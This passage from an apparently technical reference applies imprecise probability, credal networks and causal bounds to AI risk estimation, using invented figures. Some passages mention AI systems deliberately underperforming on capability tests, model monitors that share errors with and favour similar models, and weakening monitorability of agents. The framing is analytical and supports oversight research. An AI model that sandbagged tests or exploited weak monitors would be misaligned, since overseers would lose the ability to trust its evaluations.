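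Pearl's three prisoners problem illustrates sure loss. Whichever name the guard gives, Dempster's rule moves Art's chance of execution from 1/3 to 1/2, while the generalized Bayes rule widens, or dilates, it to [0, 1/2]. Someone who treated 1/3 and 1/2 as fair prices would sell a $1 bet on Art's execution for 33 cents and buy it back for 50 cents after the guard spoke, losing 17 cents whatever the guard said. A guaranteed loss is a worse fault than an unhelpfully wide range. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* also shows that effects similar to dilation arise in a much broader class of theories than those that use sets of probabilities.

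### How accurate the audit has to be

An analyst can reduce or remove dilation with fairly weak knowledge about the evidence. If the analyst knows that the audit flags at least a share d of the deployments whose oversight fails, then x is at least 0.1d. The probability of failure therefore lies in [0.2d, 0.2] after a flag and in [0, 0.2(1 − d)] after no flag.

| Share of failing deployments that the audit flags | F after a flag | F after no flag |
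|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| At least 30% | 0.06 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.14 |
| At least 50% | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 |
| At least 80% | 0.16 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.04 |

With a minimum detection rate of 30%, the range still widens after either result, but by less. Dilation disappears when the minimum reaches 50%, the audit's overall flag rate. At or above that rate, a flag can't be evidence that oversight works, so the set no longer contains distributions with both positive and negative dependence. An auditor could check the detection rate by planting known faults and counting how many the audit finds.

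Capability tests will often meet a condition of this kind. In the earlier example, if at least 70% of capable systems score high, the probability of C is between 0.7 and 1 after a high score and between 0 and 0.3 after a low one. But the condition fails if capable systems may deliberately underperform. If an analyst thinks this is a real possibility and can't say how common it is, much of the dilation returns.

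### Starting from complete ignorance

Dilation turns a precise estimate into a vague one. A set of probabilities that is completely vague at the start may never become more precise, a problem known as belief inertia.

Suppose an analyst has no idea whether a system is capable, and so gives C a probability anywhere in [0, 1]. A capable system passes a certain test 90% of the time and any other system passes 10% of the time. If a member of the set starts with P(C) = h, then after one pass it has

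P(C given a pass) = 0.9h / (0.9h + 0.1(1 − h))

This is 0 when h is 0 and 1 when h is 1, and it takes every value in between as h goes from 0 to 1. The new range is therefore still [0, 1], and would remain so after a thousand passes.

Peter Walley accepted this as the natural consequence of claiming to know nothing. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that nobody should start from complete ignorance. Excluding the extremes solves the problem, but the speed of learning then depends on how much the analyst excludes. After three independent passes, the lower bound rises to 0.88 if the starting range is [0.01, 0.99], but only to 0.07 if it is [0.0001, 0.9999]. The evidence doesn't determine which starting range is right. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* takes up the dilemma this creates for philosophers who adopted sets of probabilities so that their beliefs would reflect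 only the evidence.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's own remedy was near-ignorance: a set that is completely vague about the next observation but not about everything. The best-known example is his imprecise Dirichlet model, which treats prior opinion as if it were s extra observations and lets these be divided among the possible outcomes in any proportion. If an outcome has occurred n times in N real observations, its probability next time lies between

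n / (N + s) and (n + s) / (N + s)

With no data, this is [0, 1]. The width is s / (N + s), so it shrinks as data accumulate.

Investigators could use the model to answer the question about the audit. Suppose they examine 40 flagged deployments closely and find that oversight fails in six. With s = 2, a common choice, the probability of failure after a flag is between 6/42 and 8/42, or [0.14, 0.19], instead of [0, 0.2]. The probabilities after a flag and after no flag must add up to 0.2, so the probability after no flag is between about 0.01 and 0.06. Counting more flags without checking for failures would not have narrowed either range.

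Walley wanted the starting range to be [0, 1] because he thought the probability of an event should not depend on how an analyst divides the alternatives. A uniform prior breaks this rule because it gives failure a probability of 1/2 when the outcomes are "oversight fails" and "oversight works", but 1/3 when the analyst splits "oversight works" into "the filter stops the attempt" and "the monitor stops it".

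The choice of s matters most for outcomes not yet observed, which in AI risk are often the important ones. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, consider a system with four redundant components and 36 recorded failure events, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. Before seeing the data, the engineers expected all four components to fail together in 0.5% of events. With s = 2, the estimate drops to 0.01/38, or about 0.03%. Troffaes and colleagues judge this drop far too quick, since 36 events without a total failure are weak evidence against something expected once in 200.

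Precise priors are no safer, because different ones can give very different estimates from the same data. In this case, a uniform prior gives an estimate of 2.5% for the share of total failures, and a prior designed to add little information beyond the engineers' expectations gives 0.1%.

Troffaes and colleagues instead let s vary over a range. The upper end is the number of single failures needed to halve the upper probability of a joint failure, and the lower end is the number of joint failures needed to halve the lower probability of a single failure. With a range from 1 to 10, the share of total failures lies between 0.014% and 0.11%.

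Using a range for s, the weight given to prior expectations, also widens the result when data contradict those expectations. In an example with two power lines, national statistics suggest that 10% to 20% of failures affect both lines, but 3 of the 11 recorded failures did. Letting s vary from 1 to 4 puts the estimated share at 23% to 27%, while fixing it at 4 would give 23% to 25%. An AI developer could use the same method for layers of safeguards once it had a record of their failures.

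However, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) prove in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that near-ignorance can prevent any learning when observations are imperfect. Suppose the investigators sometimes mistake working oversight for failed oversight, and vice versa. Even if both error rates are one in a million and known exactly, the interval for the probability that the next deployment fails stays at [0, 1], however many deployments they examine.

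The reason is that the set includes priors that assign almost all their probability to oversight never failing. A single failure would rule that out if observations were perfect, but if investigators can make mistakes, the set always contains a prior extreme enough for all six failures to be explained as mistakes. The successes can be explained the same way under priors that assign almost all their probability to oversight always failing. With a single ordinary prior, an error rate of one in a million would hardly matter.

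This is an obstacle for AI because the people or language models that grade a test are rarely free of error. Piatti and colleagues suggest developing models of weak belief that are stronger than near-ignorance. In practice, an analyst can rule out near-certain priors from the start and show how the result changes with the cutoff.

### Discarding members that fit the data badly

Another remedy uses the data to set the cutoff. The analyst removes any distribution that gave the observed evidence a very low probability, then conditions the rest as usual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to work by Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, and notes that the details have yet to be worked out.

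Suppose the analyst who starts with [0, 1] for C discards every member that assigned the test results less than a tenth of the probability assigned by the best-fitting member. After one pass, the worst member assigned the result a probability of 0.1 and the best assigned it 0.9, so all members survive and the range is still [0, 1]. After two passes, the worst assigned the results 0.01 and the best assigned them 0.81. Only members that started with P(C) of at least 0.089 survive, and the range jumps to [0.89, 1]. With a cutoff of one-hundredth, it would still be [0, 1]. This rule lets the analyst narrow the range, but one more test or a slightly different cutoff can change the answer abruptly.

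Discarding distributions from the set does not reduce dilation. In the audit example, every distribution assigns a probability of exactly 0.5 to a flag, so they all fit the result equally well and the range stays at [0, 0.2]. Narrowing it requires data on how often oversight fails in the deployments the audit flagged.

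## When the causal structure itself is uncertain

A credal network allows for uncertain probabilities, but analysts still have to choose its arrows. They may disagree about which arrows to include, which way they point, and whether an influence raises or lowers the risk.

In the shared-cause model, the pace of AI progress affects C (the AI system can give dangerous help), M (someone attempts misuse) and F (oversight fails). The arrow to F is probably the most doubtful. Fast progress could overwhelm the people who monitor AI systems, frighten developers into watching them more closely, or make no difference to oversight. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the probability that C and M both occur is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 when progress is fast and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 when it is slow. Each pace has a probability of 0.5, so the chance of harm is

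0.5 × 0.24 × P(F given fast) + 0.5 × 0.02 × P(F given slow)

| Effect of fast progress on oversight | F if fast | F if slow | Calculation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens it | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.0216 + 0.0002 | 0.0218 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0120 + 0.0010 | 0.0130 |
| Strengthens it | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.0024 + 0.0018 | 0.0042 |

F averages 0.1 in every row, so all three models have the same marginals, but their estimates differ by a factor of five. Separate studies of misuse and oversight couldn't show which model is right. A record of how often oversight failed when people attempted misuse would help, because oversight should fail against 14% of attempts under the first model, 10% under the second and 6% under the third.

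### Averaging over graphs or keeping the range

An analyst can give each graph a weight and average the results. Equal weights give (0.0218 + 0.0130 + 0.0042)/3 = 0.0130, which is also the figure for the graph with no arrow from progress to oversight. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether the analyst is sure that progress doesn't affect oversight or has no idea what it does. The average also depends on the weights. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in the order of the table, give 0.017, and the reverse order gives 0.009.

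The other response is to keep all three graphs and report the range, [0.0042, 0.0218]. This needs no weights, but a single far-fetched graph can set either end. An analyst also can't include every possible graph and has to decide which are plausible enough, because there are 543 ways to connect four variables without a loop and about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to connect ten.

An analyst can also take an intermediate position, such as assuming only that each graph deserves a weight of at least 0.2, which gives a range of [0.0095, 0.0165]. A credal network can represent all of these positions with one extra variable that selects the graph. A precise distribution for this variable gives the average, complete ignorance gives the full range, and a credal set gives something in between.

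Participants at the AI risk modeling workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were moving toward the view that the field needs several models, partly because different questions require different ones. A model for deciding whether a system has crossed a risk threshold has to be clear near the threshold, while a model for comparing safeguards has to get the causal pathways right. Jackson and colleagues also recommend ensembles, in which analysts build several models on different assumptions and compare or average the results. They point to Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted past data. In weather forecasting, this method produces well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw ensemble.

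Weather forecasters can check their models every day, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened. Suppose the three graphs start with equal weights and ten years pass without harm. If the years are independent, the weights move only to 30%, 33% and 36% under Bayes' theorem, and the average falls from 0.0130 to 0.0125. Near misses are much more informative. If people attempt misuse ten times during a year of fast progress and oversight fails twice, the weights become 59%, 38% and 3%, and the average for a later year rises to 0.018. But Jackson and colleagues note that near misses in AI are poorly documented. They also see a dilemma in validating a model, because waiting for the outcomes that could test it defeats its purpose.

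Without such tests, the weights mostly express the analysts' opinions, and averaging may make those opinions look like measurements. It seems better to report the range, along with the average if a decision needs one number.

Jackson and colleagues argue that disagreement between models is useful because it shows which assumptions matter most. They add that models with very different estimates may still rank safeguards in the same order. The table tests this idea on two hypothetical policies. The first halves misuse regardless of the pace of progress, and the second prevents two-thirds of the oversight failures that would occur under fast progress.

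| Effect of fast progress on oversight | Harm with no policy | Halve misuse | Prevent two-thirds of failures under fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens it | 0.0218 | 0.0109 | 0.0074 |
| None | 0.0130 | 0.0065 | 0.0050 |
| Strengthens it | 0.0042 | 0.0021 | 0.0026 |

The second policy is better in the first two models and slightly worse in the third. The ranking therefore depends on whether fast progress strengthens oversight, a specific question that researchers can study.

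Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it may appear. If the same experts supplied the numbers for every model, or if every model leaves out the same arrow, the results can agree and all be wrong. The workshop participants suggested checking whether a model's results stay stable when its inputs change. This check can expose a fragile model, but a model with the wrong sign on an arrow could still pass.

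### Observing oversight and changing it

Arrows matter even more when we want to predict a policy's effect. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether strict oversight prevents harm and has records of 1,000 deployments (all figures are invented). Of the 600 deployments under strict oversight, 30 caused harm, as did 20 of the 400 under lax oversight. The harm rate is 5% in both groups, so strict oversight appears to have no effect.

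Developers, however, often apply the strictest oversight where the risk is highest. The same records could break down like this:

| Deployments | Strict oversight | Lax oversight |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 27 harmful out of 450 (6%) | 6 harmful out of 50 (12%) |
| Low-risk | 3 harmful out of 150 (2%) | 14 harmful out of 350 (4%) |
| All | 30 harmful out of 600 (5%) | 20 harmful out of 400 (5%) |

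In this case strict oversight halves the harm rate at each level of risk. The benefit doesn't show in the overall figures because most of the strictly overseen deployments were riskier to begin with. Statisticians call a common cause like the risk level a confounder.

Judea Pearl's notation separates the two questions. P(harm given strict) is the harm rate among deployments that happen to have strict oversight, here 5%. P(harm given do(strict)) is the harm rate if someone imposed strict oversight on every deployment. To calculate it, an analyst deletes the arrows into oversight, since its level no longer depends on the risk, and keeps the rest of the graph. Half of the deployments are high-risk, so the result is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 2% = 4%. With lax oversight everywhere, the rate would be 8%, so strict oversight lowers it by 4 percentage points.

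The direction of an arrow can matter in the same way. Suppose misuse (M) has probability 0.2, oversight failure (F) has probability 0.1, and both occur together with probability 0.04. Weak oversight may attract misuse (F → M), or misuse may wear down the monitoring staff (M → F). Either graph can produce these figures, so no amount of data on M and F alone would be enough to distinguish them. But if a developer made oversight perfect, the probability of misuse would fall to about 0.18 in the first graph and stay at 0.2 in the second.

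### Bounds when the confounder is hidden

The regulator could calculate the effect because the records included the risk level. Without it, the data show only that 60% of deployments had strict oversight, that 3% of all deployments had strict oversight and were harmful, and that 2% had lax oversight and were harmful.

To find the harm rate under universal strict oversight, the regulator would need to know what would have happened to the 40% of deployments that were actually lax. Perhaps none of them would have caused harm, or perhaps all would. The rate is therefore between 0.03 and 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43. Under universal lax oversight, the unknown part is the 60% that were strict, so the rate is between 0.02 and 0.02 + 0.60 = 0.62. The effect of strict oversight then has these limits:

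- Lower: 0.03 − 0.62 = −0.59
- Upper: 0.43 − 0.02 = 0.41

Strict oversight might prevent harm in up to 59% of deployments or cause it in up to 41%. Swanson, Hernán and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables*, trace these bounds to the epidemiologist James Robins (1989) and the economist Charles Manski (*Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, 1990). Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Data narrow that range to a width of exactly 1, so it always includes zero. More deployment records wouldn't narrow it further, because each record shows what happened under only one level of oversight.

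### Assumptions that narrow the range

Determining the direction of the effect requires an added assumption. One option is to assume that strict oversight never causes harm that lax oversight would have avoided, which lowers the upper limit to 0. This assumption could be wrong, because strict oversight could cause harm by giving a developer the confidence to release a system too early.

Another option is to use existing beliefs about the confounding. Suppose that, with equal oversight, the deployments that are now strict would cause harm at least as often as the lax ones. If the lax deployments were made strict, their harm rate would then be at most 5%, so the rate under universal strict oversight is at most 5%. By the same reasoning, the rate under universal lax oversight is at least 5%, so the effect again can't be above 0.

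Neither assumption changes the lower limit of −0.59, which requires the absurd possibility that every strict deployment would have caused harm under lax oversight. A cap on the harm rate rules out that possibility. If no large group of deployments would have a harm rate above 20% under either kind of oversight, the unknown parts shrink to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the range becomes [−0.11, 0.09].

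An instrument can also help. This is something that changes oversight, affects harm only by changing oversight, and has no connection to the hidden risk factors. The standard example is a randomized trial in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment. For AI, a company could hold a lottery that tells half of its teams to use strict oversight. Suppose 90% of the deployments told to be strict are strict, along with 30% of the others:

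| | Strict and harmful | Lax and harmful | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be strict (90% are) | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Not told (30% are strict) | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.06 |

The averages of the two rows match the earlier data. Among the deployments told to be strict, only 10% are lax, so the harm rate under universal strict oversight lies between 0.035 and 0.135. Among those not told to be strict, 30% are strict anyway, so the harm rate under universal lax oversight lies between 0.035 and 0.335. The effect of strict oversight therefore lies in [−0.30, 0.10]. The width of this interval, 0.4, is the sum of the 10% and 30% of deployments in the two groups that did not follow the lottery's result.

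| Assumption | Range for the effect of strict oversight |
|---|---|
| None | −0.59 to 0.41 |
| Strict oversight never causes harm | −0.59 to 0 |
| Strict deployments are at least as risky as the rest | −0.59 to 0 |
| Harm rate of at most 20% | −0.11 to 0.09 |
| Harm rate of at most 20%, and strict deployments at least as risky | −0.11 to 0 |
| Lottery | −0.30 to 0.10 |
| Lottery, and harm rate of at most 20% | −0.06 to 0.02 |

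Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, found the tightest possible bounds for data of this kind. They sort cases by how oversight would respond to the lottery and how harm would respond to oversight. Oversight could be strict regardless of the lottery, lax regardless, strict only if told, or strict only if not told. Harm could occur always, never, only under strict oversight, or only under lax oversight. This makes 4 × 4 = 16 types. Each observed frequency is the sum of the shares of certain types, so a linear program can find the shares that fit the data and make the effect largest or smallest. In the lottery example, this method gives the same range as the simpler calculation.

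If the lottery never leads a team to do the opposite of what it was told, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from deployments whose oversight the lottery never changes. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) shows that the Balke-Pearl bounds then come from filling in the most extreme outcomes for such cases. Here, 30% of deployments are always strict and 10% never are. For the 60% that follow the lottery, strict oversight cuts the harm rate from 5% to 1.7%. A regulator considering a rule that only those teams would follow can use this estimate directly.

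The bounds can be narrow. In Balke and Pearl's fictitious lawsuit, a company mails samples of an antacid to a random 10% of households. The bounds prove that the drug lowers the risk of ulcers by 15 to 23 percentage points, even though people who take it develop ulcers more often than people who don't (50% against 26%). Households that received a sample took the drug less often than other households (31% against 64%) and had more ulcers (81% against 36%), which makes sense only if the drug protects people.

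Balke and Pearl also consider people like the plaintiff, who received the sample, took the drug and developed an ulcer. At least 93% of them would have avoided the ulcer if they hadn't taken the drug. A treatment can therefore help on average and still have caused a particular injury. The same is true of safeguards, so a review of one AI incident may reach a different conclusion about a safeguard than a study of its average effect.

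The lottery may not meet the conditions for an instrument, since teams it tells to be strict might also become more careful in other ways. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) notes that data can sometimes expose such a failure. If the lottery affects harm only through oversight, the share of deployments told to be strict that are strict and harmful, plus the share of the other deployments that are strict and harmless, can't exceed 1. But when harm is rare the first share is tiny, so this test would miss most violations. Measuring other features of the deployments is more promising, since *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) shows that such data can narrow the bounds considerably.

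### Causal questions as credal networks

Balke and Pearl's method suits small problems with a known form. *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) generalizes it. In a structural causal model, each observed variable is an exact function of its parents and a hidden variable, which accounts for everything the model leaves out. The analyst usually has no direct knowledge of the hidden variables, but the data restrict their probabilities.

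In the oversight example without a lottery, one hidden variable determines both the level of oversight and how harm would respond to it. Each observed frequency then covers two types:

| Observed | Share | Types that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, harmful | 0.03 | Always harmful; harmful only if strict |
| Strict, harmless | 0.57 | Never harmful; harmful only if lax |
| Lax, harmful | 0.02 | Always harmful; harmful only if lax |
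| Lax, harmless | 0.38 | Never harmful; harmful only if strict |

The data fix the total for each row but not how it divides between the two types. The possible divisions form a credal set for the hidden variable. Every other table in the network contains only zeros and ones, because the hidden variable determines the observed ones. To study an intervention, the analyst removes the arrows into oversight, sets oversight to strict or lax, and runs an ordinary credal network algorithm.

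The effect of strict oversight is the share harmful only under strict oversight minus the share harmful only under lax oversight. The first share is at most 0.03 + 0.38 = 0.41 and the second is at most 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59, which gives the earlier range of [−0.59, 0.41]. If the data determine the answer to a question, the lower and upper bounds are equal. An analyst can also add judgments as constraints, for example by setting the share harmful only under strict oversight to zero.

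This is also a way to handle uncertainty about the graph. The hidden variable stands for any common cause of oversight and harm, so the bounds hold whether the confounder is the system's risk level, the developer's safety culture or something nobody has thought of.

The drawback is that the number of types grows very quickly with the number of parents. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents can respond in 2^(2^k) ways, which is 16 for two parents and 65,536 for four. In tests with only six values per hidden variable, Zaffalon and colleagues got approximate answers within a minute for networks of up to 38 observed variables, even when more than one path connected the same two variables.

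*Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for larger problems. It starts from random guesses about the hidden probabilities and adjusts each guess until it fits the data. Every successful run gives one possible answer, and the spread of these answers approximates the range. The paper applies the method to a model of whether terminally ill cancer patients die at home, as most prefer, or in a hospital. For each of three interventions, it estimates the probability that the intervention would decide where a patient dies. The range was 0.30 to 0.31 for a home-care service, 0.03 to 0.10 for making patients more aware that they are dying, and 0.06 to 0.10 for doing the same with families. The home-care service is clearly the best choice, although the data came from an existing model instead of patient records. Like local search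 in credal networks, the method can miss the extremes of the range.

Zaffalon and colleagues also warn that bounds aren't guaranteed unless the analyst knows the functions that link the variables. In their example, data on 700 patients imply that a treatment decides whether a patient recovers in at most 1.5% of cases, but the true value is 15% in a model that could have produced the same data. The example is less worrying than it sounds because that model is very unlikely to produce such data. It predicts recovery for 47% of treated women, but only 1 of 110 recovered, which would happen under the model in fewer than one in 10²⁸ samples. The bounds treat observed frequencies as exact, so the warning matters more for small samples. With records of twenty deployments, the analyst should treat the frequencies as ranges too.

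### Feedback

These methods all require a graph without loops, but AI developers and people who misuse AI respond to each other. A more capable system prompts stricter oversight, which discourages misuse, and the developer may then relax oversight after a period with little misuse. Jackson and colleagues list the static nature of current models as one of the field's open problems. Attackers and defenders adapt to each other during a single attack, which may last hours or weeks, and their methods also change from month to month.

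A time-sliced network (often called a dynamic Bayesian network) removes the loop by giving each variable a copy for each period. Misuse this quarter can then affect oversight next quarter, and all the arrows point forward in time.

Suppose the system is capable throughout, and oversight each quarter is either weak or strong. Someone attempts misuse in 30% of quarters with weak oversight and 10% of quarters with strong oversight. After an attempt under weak oversight, the developer switches to strong oversight 80% of the time. After a quarter with strong oversight and no attempt, the developer switches back to weak oversight 10% of the time. Otherwise oversight stays the same. The probability of switching from weak to strong is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and from strong to weak it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the long run the two switches must be equally frequent, so oversight is weak in 0.09/(0.09 + 0.24),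 or about 27.3%, of quarters. Attempted misuse coincides with weak oversight in 0.273 × 0.3, or about 8.2%, of quarters.

Now suppose a deterrence program halves misuse under both kinds of oversight. A static model would keep oversight weak in 27% of quarters and predict that the share of quarters with both misuse and weak oversight also halves, from 8.2% to 4.1%. But with fewer attempts, the developer tightens oversight less often and relaxes it slightly more often. Oversight is then weak in 44% of quarters, and misuse coincides with weak oversight in 6.6% of all quarters, a reduction of only 19%.

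The extra realism requires more estimates. The first network in this reference needed seven probabilities for C, M and F. Suppose in a time-sliced version, C depends on its previous value, F depends on the current C and the previous M and F, and M depends on the current C and F. This version needs 17 probabilities, including those for the first period, even if the tables never change. If the tables can change, each new quarter adds another 14.

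Credal sets can make this burden lighter. The oversight example is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. An imprecise Markov chain uses a credal set for each row of the table of moves. Suppose the developer's chance of relaxing after a quiet quarter is between 5% and 20%, and may vary within that range from one quarter to the next. If oversight starts out strong, the probability that it is weak has these bounds:

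| Quarters later | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Long run | 0.16 | 0.43 |

In the long run, the chance that misuse occurs while oversight is weak in a given quarter is between 4.7% and 12.9%. The range eventually stops widening because misuse under weak oversight repeatedly prompts the developer to tighten oversight. The algorithm works through one period at a time, so long forecasts take little extra computation.

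The length of each period also matters. A quarterly model can't show an attacker and a monitoring team reacting to each other within hours, while an hourly model would need data that no developer has published. Jackson and colleagues mention simulating the individual attackers and defenders, or frequently revising a static model, as alternatives. Workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up with the revisions. Revisions also come too late to warn a developer that a successful deterrence program may weaken its own oversight.

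## Estimating dependence from data and expert judgement

Researchers have measured how strongly AI systems' abilities rise together, how often different systems make the same mistakes, and whether more capable systems are better protected. They have far less data on how capability affects misuse, so analysts have to rely on expert judgement for that link.

### How capabilities rise together

AI systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured this in *benchmark correlations* and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the systems.) The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

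Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks across 96 configurations of frontier models (each configuration is one model at one reasoning setting). Zhu then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain many correlations. The largest factor accounted for about three-quarters of the variation that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, among 156 models, but its data came from the same leaderboard, so it adds little independent support.

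Much of this correlation reflects progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. An analyst who is unsure about a system due next year already knows roughly when it will appear, and so needs the correlation among models of similar age. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79 with each other and 0.7 with release date. Among models released at the same time, the correlation would be about

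(0.79 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.59

When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no drop. In a study by Ryan Kearns that Zhu describes, adjusting for model size instead reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

For a short attack, the choice among these figures matters less than whether the analyst includes any correlation. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the analyst's estimate of each step's chance of success has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected chance that both steps succeed is 0.090 if the two estimates are independent, 0.109 if their correlation is 0.48, and 0.122 if it is 0.79.

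The correlation's cause matters more for policy. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations. One deep ability may underlie all the scores, so that improving it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees a weaker pattern in the data as slight evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic's Claude models have been unusually good at acting as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced math, which fits the company's priorities.

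If the second explanation is right, a developer could hold back a dangerous ability while improving the others, and the historical correlation would no longer apply. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier systems, reports early evidence that removing harmful data from training can do this. An analyst who used past correlations to predict the effect of removing that data would wrongly assume that correlations observed in the past still hold after a developer intervenes.

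These studies also bear only on C, the event that the AI system can give dangerous help, and only indirectly. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, instruction following and professional work. A high score suggests that dangerous abilities are more likely, but it doesn't show that the system would help a real attacker, or that anyone would try to use it for an attack.

### Systems that make the same mistakes

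Developers increasingly use one AI system to check another, and this works poorly if both make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards:

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
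| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models in the panel would also lower the vote's accuracy, so shared errors are probably not the only reason it did worse than the best model.

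The agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often a checker fails when the model it checks does. Suppose a checker would be wrong on 40% of the questions the other model gets wrong, and approves any answer that matches its own. If both picked at random among three wrong options, the checker would approve about 13% of the other model's mistakes. If they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, it would approve 24%.

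A measure called error consistency comes closer to what a risk model needs. It counts how often two systems are both right or both wrong, and compares this with chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent systems that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree in this way on 91%, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. When two systems are equally accurate, error consistency equals the correlation between their errors, so it can be used in the earlier formula for two layers of oversight. There, a correlation of 0.5 raised the chance that both layers fail from 1% to 5.5%.

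Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, they found that errors overlapped more as accuracy rose, even though they compared only models from different developers. In a second experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and similarity and score were still correlated, at between 0.35 and 0.65, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor from another company may therefore be less independent than it appears.

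Almost all of this evidence comes from exam-style questions, which differ from monitoring for misuse. Developers can train a monitor specifically for misuse or give it information that the first system lacks, which might reduce the overlap in their failures. But attackers, unlike exam questions, can adapt and look for a weakness that several safeguards share, which could increase the overlap. These studies therefore don't provide a correlation that can be used directly in a model of safeguards, though they do show that zero correlation is a poor default.

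### Capability and the strength of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compared systems' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Test scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Safeguard strength depended mostly on how much effort developers had put into the safeguards, and varied widely between types of misuse. Expert testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, but in one comparison of two systems released six months apart, they needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the safeguards of the better-protected one.

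The Institute calls the correlation minimal, and an analyst might conclude that F (oversight fails) is independent of C. But an R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 in one direction or the other, which isn't small when failures are rare. In the running example, C has probability 0.5 and F has 0.1, so their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3. With a correlation of plus or minus 0.31,

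P(C and F) = 0.5 × 0.1 ± 0.31 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05 ± 0.0465

Oversight would then fail for either 19% of capable systems or fewer than 1%. If M (someone attempts misuse) is independent of both other events, the chance of harm is 0.019 or 0.0007, compared with 0.01 if all three were independent. A correlation between scores doesn't carry over exactly to yes-or-no events, but the example shows how much a weak correlation can change the estimated chance of harm.

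A low correlation can also result from two strong effects that cancel. The Institute notes that a more capable system may be easier to attack if its defenses don't improve with it, for example because a weaker model is monitoring it. Developers may also put more effort into protecting their most capable systems. The two effects would no longer cancel if developers' efforts fell behind, so it seems better to include developer effort as a variable in the network than to leave out the arrow from C to F.

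Some evidence suggests that the relationship is changing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch undesirable behavior by AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Their work mainly concerns what agents do on their own, so it is only indirect evidence about misuse by people.

Tests of safeguards measure what skilled people can do when they try, but not how often people try in practice. An answer that gets past a safeguard may also be inaccurate or useless to a novice.

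### Asking experts about misuse

The data are weakest for the link between C and M. Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. They expect attacks carried out without AI to become hard to find as AI spreads into ordinary work. That would make P(M given not C), the baseline for measuring AI's effect, harder to estimate each year.

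Analysts can ask experts for the conditional probabilities directly. One useful design has each expert estimate the annual risk with and without a dangerous capability, and with and without strong safeguards. An expert might answer as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous capability | 1.5% | 0.3% |

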